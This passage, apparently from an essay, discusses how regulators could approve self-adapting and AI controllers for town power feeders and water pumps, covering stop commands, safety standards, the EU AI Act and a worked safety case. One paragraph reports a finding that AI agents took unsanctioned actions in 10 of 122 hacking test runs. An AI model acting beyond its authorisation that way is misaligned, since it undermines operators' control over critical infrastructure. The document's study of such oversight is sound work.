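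That alarm should also cover the controller's output. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Suppose a pump can deliver 100 cubic metres an hour, customers use 60, and a leak grows by 5 every week. The controller keeps the tank at its normal level for eight weeks by pumping more. Then the pump reaches its limit and the level starts to fall. An alarm that sounds when pumping and metered use differ by 10 cubic metres an hour would reveal the leak after two weeks.

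A stop command must switch off the program that makes decisions and also reach work that is already waiting. Gleb Tsipursky's 2026 Water Online column makes the second point in its title, *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*. Suppose a controller has told three stations to start their pumps at two, three and four in the morning. If an operator stops the controller at half past one, the stations will still start the pumps unless the command also cancels the instructions stored there. Each station should confirm the cancellation, and stored instructions should expire if the link fails. The command must also block learning updates that are waiting to be installed, and leave the equipment under a rule that can run it safely.

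Stopping the controller is useful only if something else can take over. Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. If each of three daily shifts runs a water network manually for half an hour, that is about 6 per cent of the day. Even if manual control uses 10 per cent more energy, the day's energy use rises by only about 0.6 per cent. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training also has to include general problem-solving. Manual operation kept some American water systems running during the 2026 attacks, but nobody can operate 1,000 inverters by hand. Operators could instead practise running the feeder with all the inverters on their fixed fallback rule.

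None of this helps in events as fast as the final seconds of the Iberian blackout. Bainbridge argued that when a failure unfolds within a few seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, nobody should build the plant.

### What operators already leave uninspected

Supporters of learned controllers can reply that operators don't fully inspect their present systems either. Operators don't follow every calculation of the software that schedules generators, or know the settings of thousands of relays. Bainbridge similarly argued in 1983 that a person cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, only whether its decisions seem acceptable. Requiring operators to understand every weight of a neural network would therefore be stricter than what the industry requires for existing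 equipment.

This reply works best for a frozen controller whose decisions are slow enough to check. Engineers can test a proposed pump schedule from a conventional optimiser or a neural network by calculating every tank level for the next day, without knowing how the program found the schedule.

The comparison is weaker for controllers that keep changing. An operator may not know a relay's settings, but a protection engineer can look them up and calculate when the relay will trip. That calculation stays valid until someone changes the settings. A specialist may have no comparable description of a neural network that retrained last night, and an analysis of the previous version may no longer apply.

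Existing practice is also a poor benchmark for safety. Some trip thresholds were too low before the Iberian blackout, and anyone with access to the settings could have read them. Readable settings help only if someone checks them, as German engineers did with the 50.2 hertz rule.

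## What would a regulator need to see before approving one?

A regulator would have to judge a self-adapting controller against the systems utilities already run, which receive less scrutiny than one might expect.

### What existing control systems have to pass

When a utility orders a field controller, engineers usually test its program twice, first in the factory with simulated signals and then on site with the real sensors and equipment. At a pumping station, for example, they might raise the level signal to nine metres and check that the pump stops. The tests cover only the situations on an agreed list. For small solar inverters, a laboratory tests a sample of each model, and installers only check the settings of the rest. A self-adapting inverter would soon differ from the sample the laboratory tested.

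Proofs that a field controller's program satisfies stated properties are rare, and utilities seldom have to supply them. CERN, the European physics laboratory, developed a tool that checks programs against such properties.

Devices that prevent accidents must meet a higher standard. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). A function that works continuously must fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours at SIL 1, and less than once in a million hours at SIL 2. By the calculation used earlier for failure-free trials, showing this through testing alone would take 34 years for SIL 1 and 342 years for SIL 2. Assessors therefore rely heavily on how engineers designed and checked the device. Rockwell Automation's *SIL Requirements*, part of a manual for safety controllers, permits operation at SIL 2 or 3 only with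 a safety signature, a code that identifies the approved program. A program that rewrote its own safety logic could not keep its signature. Ordinary voltage control and pump scheduling usually have no SIL, because separate devices such as relays and overflow switches provide the protection.

After installation, the main safeguard is change control. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, mandatory for the North American bulk grid, classify computer systems as high, medium or low impact. For high- and medium-impact systems, utilities must keep a baseline, which is a record of the approved software and settings, and authorise every change to it. But most systems are low impact and have fewer requirements, as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order No. 918* (2026) acknowledges. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) found that most of the equipment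 that runs generation, transmission and balancing is now outside the medium- and high-impact rules. It also found persistent gaps in basic work such as listing equipment, recording its configuration and installing security patches. SCADA data often crosses public telephone networks without encryption.

Under the commission's order, utilities will have to verify remote users, protect their login details and detect malicious traffic at low-impact sites with outside connections. Two members of the public objected that detecting an intruder is of little use without a deadline for responding. The commission declined to add one because utilities must already have incident response plans and NERC intends to write better guidance on them. The objection is stronger for controllers that learn from their own data, because a slower response gives an intruder more time to influence the training.

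None of these standards covers a town's distribution feeders or its water system. A 2018 US law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computers, and to prepare an emergency plan. Braham, Minnesota, where attackers shut down the treatment plant in July 2026, has about half that many residents.

A draft NERC guideline for large solar and wind plants may be a better model for self-adapting controllers, because owners would keep collecting evidence after the handover. According to a presentation from Texas RE, which enforces NERC's standards in Texas, the guideline would have owners check the plant as built, test it, monitor it after commissioning, compare it with its computer model and repeat the tests periodically.

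### Standards and laws on AI

At SIL 2 and above, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against AI-based fault correction and against dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges its own functions after a fault. At SIL 1 it is neutral on both. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, summarises this as advice against any AI above SIL 1, but the standard's entry on AI covers only fault correction. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) goes further and describes AI as previously forbidden in critical infrastructure. However, designers may use a technique that the standard recommends against if they justify the choice and the assessor agrees. Neither recommendation describes a controller that retrains every night, but an assessor would probably treat one at least as strictly.

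More recent work has not filled this gap. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements for products to meet. It sorts AI technologies by how far engineers can apply existing safety standards to them.

The usual solution is to keep AI out of the safety function. A SIL-rated float switch can stop a pump before the tank overflows, while a learned controller decides when to run the pump at lower water levels. The standard then applies in full to the switch, and the learned controller needs no SIL.

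The European Union's AI Act comes closest to an approval system. Its 2024 text classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and complete a conformity assessment. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). According to the European Parliament's summary of the adopted text (2026), the delay is meant to allow time for the necessary standards and support.

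Lewis Silkin also notes that not every AI system in these sectors is high-risk. A recital in the 2024 text describes a safety component as something that protects the infrastructure but isn't needed to run it. On that reading, the Act covers an AI system that monitors water pressure for danger but might not cover one that runs the pumps. The Act's general definition is wider and includes any component whose failure endangers people. A utility with a learned pump controller would therefore need legal advice on whether the duties apply.

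The Act doesn't require a new assessment when a system changes as it learns, if the provider defined those changes in advance and documented them for the first assessment. This rule suits self-adapting controllers well, since in effect the assessor approves a range of behaviour, much as engineers prove that a controller is stable over a range of gains.

The CIP standards have no equivalent. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that a supplier's model update can change an AI tool's behaviour without changing the baseline. For example, new weights could arrive in a data file while the program's version number stays the same. According to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), NERC is considering standards based on objectives instead of particular hardware. Such standards could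 require evidence of how a controller behaves as well as a list of its files.

New York has started with disclosure. On 17 September 2026, its Public Service Commission took up a requirement for utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year (The News International, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, 2026). *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) reports that the uses include inspecting facilities, modelling outages and customer service. The regulator will learn from these reports which systems exist, but the requirement doesn't set a standard for controllers to meet.

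### The joint guidance of December 2025

The most detailed official advice is the voluntary guidance that CISA, Australia's cyber security agency and seven other agencies published in December 2025. The agencies advise utilities to check whether an established technology would do the job before considering AI. A self-tuning inverter might fail this check if a better fixed setting gave nearly the same voltages.

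The agencies advise utilities to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. Their most relevant advice for self-adapting controllers is to create points at which a person can intervene if AI is updating the control logic itself. Safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state could trigger an intervention. With 200 inverters, an engineer could approve the limits and investigate whenever an inverter reaches one.

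Every process that uses AI needs a way back to conventional automation or manual operation. Utilities should decide beforehand how poorly the AI must perform before they switch, and include possible AI failures in their emergency plans. Contracts should let the utility disable AI features and should require suppliers to report signs that the AI could take inappropriate actions.

CISA and its partners list a higher risk of cascading failure as a possible effect of unreliable AI, because actions become more tightly coupled. They do not explain how, but pumps provide an example. Suppose 12 pumping stations used to run on different schedules, and each now has a controller that learns when electricity is cheapest. All 12 may learn to start at midnight. A large motor can draw about six times its normal current for a few seconds as it starts, so 12 pumps starting together can draw about as much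 as 72 running ones. If this lowers the voltage far enough, other equipment disconnects.

The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants, because they can produce plausible but false information. The models have improved greatly since then, but newer evidence supports caution about AI agents. Ampyx Cyber cites a UK AI Security Institute report in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Those were hacking tests, so the rate is weak evidence of how often an agent would do so while scheduling pumps.

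A February post on Energy Central, a site for people in the power industry, argues that AI agents should never control systems that operate the bulk grid, because nobody can definitively audit a language model or be certain they have fixed a fault in it. The argument is reasonable for language models, but it doesn't apply to some other controllers that learn, such as an inverter that tunes one gain within proved limits.

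### A safety case for one town

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a town wants to install 200 self-adapting 10-kilowatt inverters and new controllers at 12 pumping stations, with both the inverters and the stations split evenly across four feeders. Each inverter follows a droop rule and tunes its own gain. At each pumping station, a neural network proposes a schedule for the next 24 hours and retrains every week.

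The utility doesn't ask the regulator to trust what these controllers learn. Instead, it installs simple devices that limit the damage from a bad rule:

- A limiter in each inverter caps its reactive power, so that all the inverters together can move any voltage by at most 2 per cent. The town's voltage regulators already hold every site within 3 per cent of nominal without the inverters' help, whether the sun is shining or not. The total therefore stays within the 5 per cent limit.
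- Float switches at each tank start the pump when the level falls to three metres and stop it at nine, regardless of the schedule.
- A timer at each station lets its pump start only during one particular minute in every 12. No two stations have the same minute, so the pumps cannot all start together at midnight or when power returns after an outage. A wait of up to 12 minutes makes little difference to a tank that holds several hours of water.

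A checking program also simulates each proposed pump schedule and rejects it if the water level in the tank would fall below 4 metres or rise above 8.5 metres at any time in the 24 hours. This is a form of runtime assurance.

The inverters still have to be stable together. Suppose the largest eigenvalue of the sensitivity matrix is 1 in the normal layout and 2 when a switch connects two feeders. The utility caps the gains at 0.4, so the product of gain and eigenvalue is at most 0.8. The town accepts weaker voltage control in the normal layout to avoid changing the cap before every switching operation. The fixed fallback rule has a gain of 0.2, which is also within the proved range, so any mixture of learning inverters and inverters on the fallback is stable.

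| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Event that withdraws approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stability together:** no permitted combination of gains makes the voltage oscillate | Proof for every switch layout; live trial that adds ten inverters at a time | The proof uses a linear model and leaves out the voltage regulators' tap changes | A growing oscillation, or a switch layout that the proof did not include |
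| **Cascades:** a fault in one network does not spread through the other | Simulation of all the pumps and inverters together; a live test that cuts and restores power to a feeder | Timers may drift until two pumps start together; a long power cut stops every pump without a backup generator | Two pumps start in the same minute, or inverters disconnect at a permitted voltage |
| **Tampering:** an intruder who controls every inverter and pump controller cannot push voltages or tank levels outside their limits | Inspection showing that no remote command can change the limiters, timers or float switches; security testers who start with full access to the supplier's cloud | The intruder could still switch off 2 megawatts of solar power, or attack the voltage regulators | A limiter accepts a remote command, or a controller turns out to have a factory password or an open internet connection |
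| **Updates:** learning changes only what the regulator has agreed may change | Log of every rule and its training data; reruns on another computer; new learning software runs on ten inverters and one pumping station before the rest | False training data can produce a poor rule that passes every check | A rule in service is missing from the log, or a rerun gives a different rule |
| **Fallback:** all the controllers can return to fixed rules at once | Proof for the fallback gain; live tests of whole feeders on a sunny noon and a winter evening | Nobody can test the fallback during the worst storm | A failed test, or controllers that keep switching between the two rules |
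| **Operator takeover:** staff can run the pumps by hand before any tank is empty | Timed drills without warning, at all 12 stations | Floods or illness may keep crews away | A drill takes longer than four hours, or only one crew is available |

The four-hour limit is based on how long the water in the tanks lasts. If a tank holds 100 cubic metres for each metre of depth, it has 300 cubic metres left when the float switch should start the pump, enough for six hours at a peak demand of 50 cubic metres an hour. Two crews that need half an hour for each station, including travel, can reach all 12 in three hours. They don't have to visit the 200 inverters, which switch to their fallback rule by themselves.

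Before full approval, the utility should run the controllers for a year on three feeders and keep the old fixed rule on the fourth. The comparison would show whether learning helps, but the feeders differ, so the utility should also compare each one with its own earlier records. Even a year without a failure on the three feeders, or 26,280 feeder-hours, would be compatible with a true rate of one failure a year on each feeder. A regulator could reasonably accept that rate here, because the limiters and float switches should reduce a typical failure to flickering lights, worn tap changers or wasted electricity, but it would be unacceptable for a controller that could burn equipment or empty a tank.

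The regulator therefore needs stronger evidence for the limiting devices than for the neural networks. If the float switches are the only protection against an overflow that could harm people, they should have a safety integrity level (SIL). The inspection also has to confirm that limiters described as separate really are. For example, a limit stored in the inverter's ordinary software would not protect against a malicious update from the manufacturer.

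The safety case method can also fail. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe. The last column of the table is a partial defence against this, because the utility must state there, in advance, what would prove each claim wrong. A regulator should also have an independent reviewer look for hazards missing from the table.

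If the regulator withdrew approval, the equipment should keep running, with the inverters at the fixed gain and the stations at fixed pump levels, both of which the regulator would have approved at the start. Retuning a gain between zero and 0.4 would need no further permission, but raising the cap, changing the learning software or adding a fifth feeder would.

### The same demands on a central system

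The regulator should ask for the same table if the town instead proposes a conventional system, in which a control-room computer sends schedules to the 12 pumping stations and set points to the voltage regulators.

Some rows become easier to satisfy. The computer runs one fixed program, so a hash and a change log can show that nobody has altered it. It can also stagger the pumps without 12 separate timers. But the utility still has to show that the voltages settle when measurements arrive late, and that the stations can run safely if they all lose contact with the control room at once. The crews would do the same drill.

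The tampering row could be harder to satisfy. The attackers in Ukraine used operators' consoles to open breakers, and an intruder at this town's console could command every pump and voltage regulator. Float switches and timers would protect the tanks and motors just as well as in the self-adapting design, but an existing station may not have them, because its approval may never have required it to stay safe with an intruder in control. Many of the American water utilities attacked in July 2026 would have failed this row before the attacks, since their controllers were open to the internet.

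A regulator who applied the table only to new self-adapting systems could therefore keep a less safe existing system in service. The town would need to replace exposed modems and add float switches at existing stations under either design, and doing so would probably cost less than a year's trial of learned controllers.
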